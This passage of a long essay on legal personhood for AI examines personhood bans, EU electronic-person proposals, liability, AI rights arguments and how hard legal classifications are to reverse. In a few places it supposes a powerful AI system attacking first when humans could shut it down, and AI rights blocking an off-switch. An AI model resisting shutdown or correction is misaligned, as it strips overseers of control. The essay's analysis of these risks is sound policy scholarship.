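Kentucky legislators have also proposed a ban. Ohio's bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026, when the current session ends.

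The Idaho and Utah laws covered rivers and animals as well as AI. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to speak for it. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie legal rights, though a federal judge struck the measure down the next year. Activists have also asked courts to recognise animals as persons. Idaho and Utah dealt with these ideas together, although the arguments for giving a river guardians have little to do with who should pay for a software agent's mistakes.

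The bans have changed little so far, because no American court had recognised an AI system as a person. They also don't bind the federal government or other states. Existing company law may offer a way around them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that someone could form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw from the company. The program would not be a legal person, but it would control a company that is one and can own property and sign contracts. Critics reply that many states dissolve a company that has no members left, and that judges would see through the arrangement. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers addresses this arrangement more directly than Idaho's law does.

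Ohio's bill also declares AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes. A legislature can sensibly decide that companies should not escape liability by blaming software, but a statute can't settle the factual question of whether any AI system has experiences.

### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil-law rules for robots, led by the Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but it did not change the law, because only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation.

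In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 countries published an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They argued that the proposal rested on an overestimate of what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. They also objected that a status modelled on human personhood would give robots human rights, while one modelled on companies would still need people to direct the robot.

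The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In 2019, an expert group it had appointed concluded that the status was unnecessary, because the law could and should attribute any harm to existing people or organisations. Parliament abandoned the suggestion in October 2020, in a resolution on AI liability which stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU instead chose to treat software as a product.

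### The case for tools only

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main argument against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They warned that people would use artificial persons to avoid liability, and that victims would struggle to hold those artificial persons to account.

Treating an AI agent as a separate legal person can weaken a company's incentive to make it safe. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, and a $100 safety check would remove the risk. A company that must pay for the damage expects to lose $500 without the check, so it buys the check. If the agent is a separate legal person with $2,000, and the company can lose only that amount, the company's expected loss is $20, so it saves money by skipping the check.

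In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. When he sought a refund, the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay him.

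The tools-only position is persuasive wherever an agent has an identifiable user or developer with enough money to pay damages. It is less persuasive when nobody can find the person responsible. For example, someone could rent a server anonymously, give a downloaded model some cryptocurrency and leave it running. The law could still classify the model as a tool, but a victim would have nobody to sue.

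### Limited personhood, on the model of ships

Maritime law has long dealt with shipowners who are hard to reach. If a ship damages a dock or its owner doesn't pay for repairs, the dock owner or repairer can often sue the ship itself. A court can detain the ship in port and sell it to pay the claim, even if its owner is on another continent. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision even though it was caused by a pilot whom the law required the ship to take on board. The ship's liability did not depend on whether its owner had done anything wrong.

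Courts can hold a ship liable without anyone thinking that it has rights or feelings. Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that personhood is a flexible bundle of obligations that a society can assign to an AI system without first deciding whether it is conscious. An agent might need a registered identity and a pool of money before it could sign contracts. If it caused harm, a court could seize the money or cancel the registration, which would stop honest businesses from dealing with it.

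The analogy is weak in practice because a ship is valuable, hard to copy and easy to detain in port, while a running program may be worth almost nothing to a creditor and its operator can start another copy in minutes. Limited personhood would therefore depend on the money behind the agent. If the law can require every agent to be insured, it can make the owner buy the insurance, as it does for cars, without making the agent a person. And an anonymous operator who wanted to avoid liability would not register the agent.

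Limited personhood would probably be most useful in the narrow case where an AI agent holds assets of its own and no owner comes forward, because it could give a court a procedure for reaching those assets. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests an intermediate option. The law could impose duties on AI agents, and require developers to build agents that obey them, without giving the agents any rights. A human would still have to pay when an agent broke one of those duties.

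### A fuller status

The arguments for treating ships and companies as legal persons are about other people's convenience. An AI system might also have interests of its own, which would make its case more like that of animals. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They did not claim that any system already was, but they asked companies to begin assessing their models for signs of either.

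The law can protect such interests without granting personhood, as cruelty laws do for animals that can't sue. In 2022 New York's highest court voted five to two against treating an elephant named Happy as a person who could challenge her confinement in the Bronx Zoo. Courts can still enforce animal-welfare laws, but only if officials choose to act. The main advantage of personhood for an AI system is that someone could go to court in its name, as a guardian does for a child.

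Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI systems legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They imagine humans and a powerful AI system with conflicting goals. If the law lets humans shut the system down or take what it has at any time, the system has little to gain from cooperating and some reason to attack first. Humans can predict this, so they also have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries would let both sides profit from continued trade, so each would have more to lose from conflict. A right only not to be harmed would do less to prevent conflict, because humans would have little reason to honour it.

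This argument requires only that an AI system pursues goals, not that it has experiences. It also assumes that courts could enforce the bargain against a system powerful enough to threaten humans. If they could not, property rights might give the system more resources before a conflict. The argument is also weaker for today's agents, which depend on their developers for computing power and can't easily hold out for better terms.

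A legal status based on an AI system's interests would raise problems that corporate law has never faced. A developer could create a million copies of a system in an afternoon, and courts or legislators would have to decide whether that made one person or a million. If each copy had a right not to be deleted, an ordinary software update might need a court's permission. Companies would also have an incentive to train models to produce pleas for rights whenever those rights were profitable. These problems support protecting specific interests before granting a general status, though they would not justify ignoring real suffering.

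### How the debate became tied to the word "person"

In *AI as Legal Persons* (2024), Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi, Giovanni Sartor and Gunther Teubner trace the history of these arguments and explain much of it through path dependence. In their account, the arguments depend mainly on the legal theory people begin with and on the state of the technology. Some lawyers treat personhood as a single status that an entity either has or lacks, while others treat it as a cluster of separate rights and duties. When people are optimistic about AI, they discuss broad rights, and when progress disappoints them, they return to narrow questions such as liability. Earlier decisions in related fields, such as data protection and product safety, also shape what seems possible. Novelli and his co-authors think courts are unlikely to recognise AI persons without legislation, and that AI systems would first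 have to become accepted participants in social life.

The American cases fit the prediction about courts. Judges who refused to accept AI systems as authors and inventors relied on the wording of statutes, as Smith did with "whoever". The theory about technology fits less well. AI has improved quickly since 2022, yet the states that acted in those years banned AI personhood instead of granting new rights. Rapid progress may make people more willing to discuss AI personhood and more anxious to rule it out.

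The choice between treating personhood as a single status and treating it as a cluster of separate rights and duties has mattered more. The European Parliament's 2017 proposal was about paying for damage, and a small fund and a registration number might have been enough for that. By calling the robots "electronic persons", Parliament invited an argument about human rights. Idaho's ban also treats personhood as a single status and refuses all of it, although the law grants corporations and ships some parts of that status without the others. A future proposal to let victims sue an ownerless AI agent could therefore fail merely because its drafters called the agent a person.

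## Why some classifications lasted and others fell

Of the six older classifications, only the one for films has disappeared. Broadband has the same label today as in 2002, after losing it twice. The other four are still in force, though courts have limited what each does.

| Classification | First decision | Legal basis | Who could undo it | How long it lasted | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
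| Corporations as persons | Supreme Court, from a remark in 1886 | US Constitution | Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment | 140 years, still in force | No reversal, but courts decide each right separately |
| Films as commerce | Supreme Court, 1915 | Ohio's constitution | Supreme Court; legislatures could also have closed their film boards | 37 years | Supreme Court, 1952 |
| Online platforms as non-publishers | Congress, 1996; an appeals court read the law broadly in 1997 | Statute | Congress; the Supreme Court could reject the broad reading | 30 years, still in force | One major exception in 2018; recent rulings on design |
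| Computer code as speech | Federal trial judge, 1996 | US Constitution | Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment | 30 years, partly in force | Third Circuit limited coverage in 2026 |
| Broadband as an information service | FCC, 2002 | Agency ruling on a statute | FCC until 2024; now courts or Congress | 13 years until the first reversal | FCC votes in 2015, 2017 and 2024; Sixth Circuit, 2025 |
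| Software as a literary work | Congress, 1980 | Statute, then also a treaty | Congress, but only by breaching the treaty | Almost 46 years, still in force | No reversal, but courts have narrowed it since 1992 |

### The reversal route

Congress passed Section 230 and the broadband definitions together in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, so political conditions at enactment can't explain why only one label was stable. Those conditions often affect how long a law lasts. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. In 1996 a Republican Congress and a Democratic president had to agree, so both parts of the Act should have been fragile.

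Congress has barely changed Section 230 or the definitions used to classify broadband. Broadband's label kept changing because each new FCC majority could change it, while no agency had that power over Section 230. The reclassifications stopped, at least for now, once courts took the decision away from the FCC in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because broadband also had large companies on both sides of the dispute. But those companies were there before and after 2024, so their presence doesn't explain why the reclassifications stopped.

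A classification can last even when legislators could easily change it. Any state could have abolished its film board by ordinary legislation, but most waited for the courts. Congress amends federal law tens of thousands of times in each two-year term, yet Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, describes some basic statutes as highly unamendable in practice and says political polarisation is making the problem worse. One of his examples is the Sherman Act, from which baseball has been largely exempt since 1922.

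The Supreme Court is more reluctant to overrule its readings of statutes than its readings of the Constitution. Spriggs and Hansford (2002), in *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, followed 5,971 of the Court's decisions from its 1946 to 1995 terms and found that it was 48% less likely to overrule the statutory ones in any given year. Even so, the average precedent in their model has a 97% chance of surviving fifty years.

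### Granting rights and refusing them

Corporations had every reason to defend the Supreme Court's classification of them because it gave them rights. The Court's classification of films gave distributors no rights, so they had a reason to challenge it. When the Court reversed that classification, distributors gained a right, and only the censors and their supporters lost.

Adding piano rolls and wiretaps makes the pattern look stronger. Three early rulings refused protection to film distributors, composers and telephone users, and all three eventually fell. Four classifications granted protection to corporations, programmers who publish code, software owners and online platforms, and all four survive at least in part. If three of the seven fell at random, the probability that they would be exactly the three refusals is 1 in 35.

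Broadband is an exception to the pattern, because broadband companies twice lost the information-service label that favoured them. Sales tax is another exception. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state could make a seller collect sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. Online shops benefited from this rule for 26 years, until the Court abandoned it in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018).

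The corporate and film cases differed in other ways. The film ruling was easier to abandon because it interpreted only a state constitution, and critics had less reason to fight corporate personhood after 1937, when it mattered less. Still, grants of rights are plausibly harder to reverse, because ordinary laws cannot remove a constitutional right and people who lose valuable rights may sue for compensation.

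### Organised beneficiaries

Lobbying seems to matter most when only one side is organised. Composers and piano-roll makers were both organised, and Congress settled their dispute within about a year of the Supreme Court's ruling. Section 230 got its one major exception after the technology industry split over the bill. The states that wanted to tax online sales were at least as well organised as the sellers, which may help explain why *Quill* was overturned even though it favoured a powerful industry.

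But a rule can last without anyone lobbying for it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). The paper covers more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900. Small accidents can decide a close vote, so the policies that narrowly passed should otherwise resemble those that narrowly failed. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed.

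Freitas-Groff found no sign that the policies had built up their own support. His data best fitted the explanation that people stopped paying attention after the vote. Referendums on state policies differ from legal classifications, but inattention could also explain why almost no one in Congress challenged software copyright after 1980, since few voters have an opinion on whether a program is a literary work.

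### Embeddedness

Congress dealt with both piano rolls and software, but only the choice about software became deeply embedded in Bell's sense, through TRIPS and open-source licences. In *Path Dependence, Development, and the Dynamics of Institutional Reform*, Prado and Trebilcock (2009) apply a similar idea to failed legal reforms in poorer countries. Institutions support one another, so a reformer who changes only one may achieve little or make things worse.

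This explanation is weaker for software because TRIPS, agreed in 1994, can't explain why software copyright survived its first fourteen years. Embeddedness can also result from survival, since other rules have had more time to become dependent on an old one. The treaty clauses modelled on Section 230, for example, came more than twenty years after the statute.

Even a deeply embedded legal rule can be overturned. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright* after courts had applied it in thousands of cases over forty years. The Court limited the disruption by leaving the results of earlier cases in place. A court or legislature can often limit disruption in a similar way by changing a classification only for the future, but this works less well for software copyright because new programs usually incorporate old ones.

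### Visible harm

Section 230 allows a comparison within a single statute. Kenneth Zeran and the women in the Backpage case all lost because of it, and Congress could have helped either group by amending the statute. It created an exception for victims of sex trafficking but not for victims of defamation. Child trafficking was easier for voters to understand than defamation and harder for anyone to defend. The split in the industry also helped the bill, so the visibility of the harm doesn't fully explain the difference.

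In *Litigating Policy Drift*, Hackett explains why harm from an old rule often goes unnoticed. The injury may come decades after the decision that caused it, and anyone who sues must show who caused the injury and that a court could remedy it. In a survey she cites, more than a third of women whose main hospital for reproductive care was Catholic did not know that it was. They were unlikely to connect a refused procedure with a conscience law from the 1970s.

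Wiretapping was similar, because most people under surveillance never found out. The sales-tax rule was different, because state governments could see its effect on their revenue. Visibility probably helps people start a campaign more than it helps them win. Curt Flood, for example, lost even though his complaint about baseball was famous.

### Erosion and drift

A classification can be formally reversed, or it can erode, meaning that the label stays but courts or legislators reduce its effects. Copyright law still treats software as a literary work, but competitors may copy much of what makes a program useful. Code can still count as speech, but governments have mostly won when they regulated what it does.

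A precedent can erode a great deal without being overruled. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let people sue federal officials for damages for violating the Constitution. It has never overruled *Bivens*, but it has rejected every such claim it has considered since 1980. Bradley and Grove (2025), in *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, sampled appeals court decisions on *Bivens*, on Chevron deference and on a test for government involvement with religion. They found that the appeals courts generally kept treating all three precedents as good law while the Supreme Court backed away from them. In 2018, for example, the Third Circuit wrote that Chevron deference "is open to question, but it is the law". Courts can therefore keep applying an eroded classification in ordinary cases for years.

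A precedent is also more likely to be overruled if the Supreme Court has treated it negatively in other cases. Spriggs and Hansford counted how often the Court had distinguished, limited, questioned or criticised each precedent. Each such treatment raised the yearly risk of overruling by 57%, so ten of them multiply it by about 93 (1.574 to the tenth power). In their model, a constitutional ruling decided by one vote has a 20% chance of surviving fifty years if it receives ten negative treatments spread over that period.

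By contrast, they found no clear evidence that following a precedent protects it. This fits poorly with the simplest account of path dependence, in which each repetition makes the next more likely. Repetition may well bind the lower courts, which cannot overrule the Supreme Court, without making the Supreme Court less willing to depart from a precedent.

Whether weakening a legal rule leads to its reversal probably depends on who weakens it. The Supreme Court weakened Chevron deference for years and then ended it, which it could do because it had created the doctrine. Courts can't repeal the software copyright statute, so they have narrowed it. That has made the statute more tolerable and may have reduced the pressure on Congress to replace it.

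A classification can also gain importance without anyone changing it. Political scientists call this drift, and Hackett uses "categorical freezing" for drift in which a category's boundaries stay fixed while the world changes. For instance, American independent contractors generally can't claim unemployment benefits, so the growth of app-based work has shrunk the safety net without any vote to cut it. Section 230 has also drifted, because Congress wrote it when the leading services ran message boards, and courts now have to apply the same words to feeds that select videos for each user.

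### The missing cases

These six classifications are well known partly because they lasted or caused long disputes. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people think government programmes last forever because they notice the ones that remain, such as Social Security, and not the ones that ended. He cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a federal programme has a 4 to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 34% and 40% change or end within a decade. More than half of the federal agencies created since 1946 had closed by the late 1990s.

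Some short-lived classifications appear in the history of the long-lived ones. In 1995, the court in *Stratton Oakmont* classified Prodigy as a publisher, and Congress rejected that approach less than nine months later. If the table included every such decision, early classifications would look much less durable. Other decisions fade from use. *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) found that the Court cites a typical precedent about 81% less often in its twentieth year than in its first.

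Six cases are also too few to separate five explanations. Even if each factor were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The cases are not independent either, since the Sixth Circuit used Section 230's wording to help classify broadband. Comparing the pairs can show that a factor is not enough by itself, as *Quill* does for organised beneficiaries, but it can't measure how much each factor contributes. Prado and Trebilcock similarly note that path dependence is better at explaining how an arrangement became fixed than at predicting which one will.

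The larger datasets are a more reliable guide to timing. Federal programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. Many of the policies that narrowly failed in the referendums Freitas-Groff studied passed within the next few decades, after which changes became rare. A Supreme Court precedent's risk of being overruled, by contrast, hardly changes with age. A mistaken statute is therefore easiest to correct while people still remember the argument over it. Whether the Court has begun to limit a mistaken precedent is a better sign of change than the precedent's age.

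## Which choices about AI would be hardest to reverse

This section ranks choices about AI by how hard they would be to undo if, ten years from now, most people agreed they were mistakes. The difficulty would depend first on the procedure for reversing the choice, then on what people had built on it and who would defend it. The ranking does not consider how likely each choice is, so constitutional rights for AI systems come first, as the hardest to withdraw, even though no American court is close to granting them.

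| Rank | Choice | Who could reverse it | What would depend on it | Likely defenders | Who pays if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constitutional rights for AI systems | Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment | Property, contracts, limits on shutdown | The systems, their business partners, human allies | The public, if the systems use their rights against it |
| 2 | Supreme Court ruling that AI output is fully protected speech | Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment | Product designs and legal defences | AI companies, free-speech groups | Injured users and their families |
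| 3 | Property rights for AI systems by statute | The legislature, perhaps with compensation | Assets, debts and contracts | The systems, their creditors and customers | Competitors, and people the systems harm |
| 4 | Statutory immunity for AI developers | The legislature | Investment, insurance and prices | Developers and investors | Injured people |
| 5 | Supreme Court ruling that AI output is not speech | Supreme Court; legislatures could add protection | Laws controlling what chatbots say | Governments that use the power | Users, and developers with unpopular views |
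| 6 | Statutes denying AI personhood | The legislature | Businesses that own, copy and delete AI systems | Those businesses, some religious groups | AI systems, if they have interests; victims of ownerless agents |
| 7 | Human-author rule | Congress | Free copying of machine-made works | Artists' groups, people who copy the works | Creators and inventors who rely on AI |
| 8 | Product status | The legislature, or state courts | Insurance and safety testing | Injured people and their lawyers | Developers, and users who lose useful features |
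| 9 | Tool classification under computer-access law | Ninth Circuit, Supreme Court or Congress | Shopping and browsing agents | Developers of agents | Websites that want to keep agents out |

The two ends of this order are fairly secure, but informed people could rearrange the middle.

### Constitutional rulings

AI systems are legal objects everywhere that courts or legislatures have ruled on the matter, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). The paper describes two ways a system could become a legal person instead. It could be a person only because the law makes it one, as a corporation is, or it could be a natural person like a human being, whose status the law recognises but does not create. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that only natural personhood would be irrevocable, because a state can dissolve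 any corporation it has created.

A state can close one corporation, but nobody has managed to take constitutional rights away from corporations in general since 1886. If AI systems got rights on the corporate model, regulators might likewise be able to shut down one misbehaving system while all the others kept their rights. Ehrett (2026), in the critical study *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects that lawyers could argue for AI personhood by analogy with the rights of corporations.

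AI systems could also defend their own legal status more effectively than most groups in the earlier cases, because they could earn money, hire lawyers and copy themselves. *Personhood for digital minds is good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports letting digital minds own property and trade, but not yet letting them vote, because nobody knows how to stop someone from winning an election by making copies of digital minds. Withholding the vote would protect humans less than it seems, since corporations can't vote either but, as the essay acknowledges, still lobby for favours.

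The most serious worry is that rights for AI might outlaw a compulsory off-switch, which is partly why Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and other prominent figures in AI safety oppose them. Alexander and Simon reply that American law already allows temporary limits on liberty for public safety, such as quarantine and detention before trial. They think the same principles would let the government pause an AI system, so long as someone stored its weights and current state and a safety review followed. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their reading is reasonable, but no court has applied these principles to software. Quarantine also depends on officials being able to find one person in one place, whereas a dangerous AI system might be running as thousands of copies.

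If the Supreme Court ruled that AI output is fully protected speech, most laws that restrict it by subject would have to pass strict scrutiny. Companies would design products and plan their legal defences around that rule, and courts would probably apply it to later technologies too. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, and Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, relies on that decision to argue against restrictions on newer media. A parent whose child was harmed by AI output would have to persuade the Court that her case was an exception.

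A ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output would be easier to correct than the opposite ruling, because legislatures could still protect that output by statute. A state's highest court could also protect it under the state constitution, since states may protect more speech than the First Amendment does. The companies that lost would also have far more money for a new challenge than film distributors had when the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1915.

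Some people would nevertheless consider the refusal harder to reverse than the grant. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026) argues that protecting AI output is clearly better than letting the government decide what answers an AI system may give. This concern about liberty also bears on reversibility, because a government that controls the answers could hide evidence that the ruling was a mistake or discourage people from organising against it. That is a good reason to rank the refusal higher in a country where people get most of their political information from chatbots, but the grant is probably harder to undo where people have many other sources.

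### Choices a legislature could undo

Property rights granted by statute rank third because assets accumulate. Suppose a state lets AI systems register, own money and make contracts, and ten years later 10,000 of them hold an average of $50,000. To repeal the law, the legislature would have to decide who gets $500 million. Creditors would expect payment first, and developers might claim the rest. A court would also have to decide whether a system losing its legal status could still claim compensation for its property. A legislature could avoid much of this by settling at the outset who receives the assets if it withdraws the status.

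Immunity for AI developers would be hard to reverse, even though it would create no new legal persons, because wealthy companies would defend it from the start. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish technical details. Such protection can last a long time. Section 230 and the broad immunity that Congress gave gun makers in 2005 are both still in force.

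Repeal would also come too late for many victims. Courts presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. If Congress granted immunity in 2027 and repealed it in 2037, someone injured in 2030 would probably never recover anything. Ranking immunity as harder to reverse than a ruling that AI output is not speech is a political judgement. A visible disaster could make immunity politically impossible to defend, as trafficking did for part of Section 230.

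The human-author rule ranks seventh because Congress can amend the copyright and patent statutes, and because refusing copyright leaves few people with much to lose if the rule changed. But the Copyright Office has argued that the Constitution itself requires a human author. If the Supreme Court agreed, Congress could no longer change the rule for copyright by ordinary statute, and the rule would belong near the top of the ranking.

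Product status is easy to change mainly because the companies it burdens are well organised and would press for exemptions as soon as the first large verdicts arrived. A lawyer for injured people might therefore worry more about losing product status too soon than about keeping it too long.

The tool classification has the weakest legal support because it comes from one appeals court's ruling on a temporary order, and Amazon is still fighting the case. The classification could strengthen quickly if thousands of companies build agents that depend on it.

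### Whether granting is always harder to undo than refusing

Rights are sometimes easier to withdraw than to grant, although the older classifications suggest the opposite. New Jersey's constitution of 1776 let unmarried women with enough property vote. The legislature ended this by statute in 1807, and women in the state did not regain the full right until 1920. The exclusion lasted 113 years largely because women could not vote out the politicians who had excluded them.

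A constitutional right can fail in the same way. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibits racial discrimination in voting, but Louisiana adopted rules that cut the number of registered Black voters from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, although the amendment's text had not changed. Corporations, by contrast, kept their rights because they could pay to enforce them.

Chesterman warns in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that comparing AI with oppressed humans can trivialise the achievement of human rights, because nobody has shown that AI systems feel anything. The comparison here is only about political power. Legal status is hard to revoke once its holders have assets and can sue, and refusing it is also hard to reverse if the refusal takes away the means of objecting to it.

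The personhood bans could become refusals of that kind. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in 12 states since 2022 and adds Tennessee to the three states already known to have enacted one. Any of the four could repeal its ban by an ordinary vote. But an AI system that had interests could not vote or, under the ban, go to court to protect them. Someone else would have to persuade legislators to act, and companies that owned millions of such systems would have a financial reason to resist.

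AI systems might, however, have some influence over the law without any legal status. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that they can already draft legislation and interpret contracts, and expects them to help shape the rules that govern them. For example, a legislator's staff might ask a chatbot to summarise the arguments about AI personhood. But developers decide how a model answers such questions and could train it to deny having interests.

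Repealing a ban would also not repair every harm. If a company has deleted a system and kept no copy, no later law can restore it. Nor could a law undo any suffering a system experienced while it was running. Companies can avoid the first problem cheaply by keeping a copy of each model's weights. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs less than $1,000 a year to store. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The main drawback is that someone might steal the stored weights of a dangerous model.

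In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares the risks of denying AI systems full rights and of granting them. If some AI systems are persons and the law treats them as property, then using and deleting them is morally equivalent to slavery and murder. But if the chance that they are persons is only 15%, treating them as full equals would mean saving two of them before one human in an emergency. It would also mean giving votes, money and freedom from monitoring to what are probably ordinary machines. He would rather that nobody built systems whose status is so uncertain.

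Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. AI Frontiers also doubts that today's language models should have that status, but opposes banning it. For now, the best choice is probably neither to grant personhood nor to ban it. This favors treating AI systems as property, because they remain property in the meantime and more businesses come to depend on that each year. But waiting does little harm while there is little evidence that current systems have interests, and a ban would add nothing to existing law.

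### Narrow rulings, flexible definitions and separate rights

Courts can leave later questions open by ruling narrowly. At an event held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC said that some of what developers do is expressive, but not everything about a chatbot is speech. A court that agreed could rule on one feature at a time.

A Minnesota case will test this approach. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude pictures of real people. Techdirt, a website strongly critical of such apps, still considered the ban far too broad. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, writes that the Eighth Circuit may settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable. The judges could assume for the sake of argument that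 the pictures are speech, as Judge Richey did with encryption code, and decide only the state-of-mind question.

A narrow ruling leaves the next company and the next victim unsure of the law, and both must pay lawyers to find out. Later courts may also quote it as if it were a broad one. Narrow rulings are still worthwhile on constitutional questions, where a mistake in a broad ruling could last for generations.

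If a court bases its ruling on a statute instead of the Constitution, Congress can correct the ruling by amending the statute. This helps only if Congress pays attention, so the court should say plainly which words would need to change.

Legislators can also let an agency update a definition. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can change that number without a new act. Dickinson and Frazier criticise American bills with similar thresholds because many more models than intended soon exceed them. This is a fair criticism, because a company at a tenth of the limit will cross it in about 20 months if the computing power it uses grows fourfold each year. An agency could raise the number in that time, but a legislature probably would not.

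This method works better for a number than for a contested label. As with broadband, courts may limit even an express delegation, and each new president's appointees may change the label.

Granting AI systems separate rights is probably the best safeguard in deciding their legal status, because a legislature can withdraw one right without disturbing the rest. Schwitzgebel calls this approach "patchy rights". A system might have protection against destruction and some freedom of speech, for example, but no right to reproduce or vote. Officials could pause or modify it more readily than they could detain a human, but only through a set procedure. He suggests capping a system's income and wealth, since a system with no property would depend entirely on others and one with unlimited property could become very powerful.

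He considers a neater alternative, giving a system legal weight in proportion to the chance that it is a person, but finds it less workable. A system with a 15% chance would get 15% of a human's weight, so rescuers would save seven such systems before one human (7 × 0.15 = 1.05), but not six (6 × 0.15 = 0.9). The rule fails in an ordinary lawsuit, because a person who cheated the system out of $1,000 and had to pay 15% of the usual damages would owe $150 and keep $850.

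States can use the same approach to refuse only specific rights. AI Frontiers suggests that states worried about particular dangers could ban AI marriage, voting or stock market access and leave other questions open. A state could then let victims collect from an ownerless agent's funds without having to repeal a general ban on personhood. Separate rights might still expand by analogy, as corporate rights did, so a statute should specify that granting one right does not imply another.

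### Whether sunset clauses work

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the law's supporters must win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to repeal it. The evidence on how well these clauses work is mixed, although they seem ideal for a technology nobody understands yet.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for an immunity with an expiry date. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure that money would be available after an accident and to remove a barrier to private investment. The act limits what the industry must pay, and Congress at first authorised this protection for ten years. Congress then extended it four times, the last time until 2025, according to an early version of a Congressional Research Service report. In 2024, according to the updated report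 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), Congress extended it by another 40 years to the end of 2065, which would bring its total length to 108 years.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* says that renewal is needed because investment requires certainty about liability, and AI developers would make the same argument. Critics call the liability limit an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say the law pays victims more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would. Even if the authority had expired, reactors that were already protected would have stayed protected for as long as they operated. An AI immunity drafted the same way would keep protecting every model released before the deadline.

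The deadlines may still have been useful despite repeated renewal, because each one gave Congress a chance to change the terms. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a clearer example. When some of its surveillance powers expired in June 2015, Congress restored them within days, but in the same law it ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In 2020 Congress let the powers expire again. The ten-year federal ban on assault weapons also ended on schedule in 2004, because its supporters could not get it renewed.

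Research on sunset clauses outside Congress is mixed. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most temporary laws in his study of Israel's parliament expired. But he found little connection between these laws and experiments or better regulation, which their advocates promise. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) reports that sunset clauses often fail to limit emergency laws, and that their success depends heavily on the quality of the review before renewal.

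Sunset laws spread among American states from 1976, when Colorado began requiring its agencies to justify their existence or close. About 36 states adopted such reviews, and 12 later dropped them because of their cost, heavy lobbying and disappointing results. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is more favourable. It summarises a study of about 60 years of state data by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who estimate that adopting sunset laws was associated with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That is roughly 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is implausibly large for a review procedure, and the estimate shrinks when they leave out poorly matched states. They also find, more plausibly, that a sunset works only if the threat of expiry is credible.

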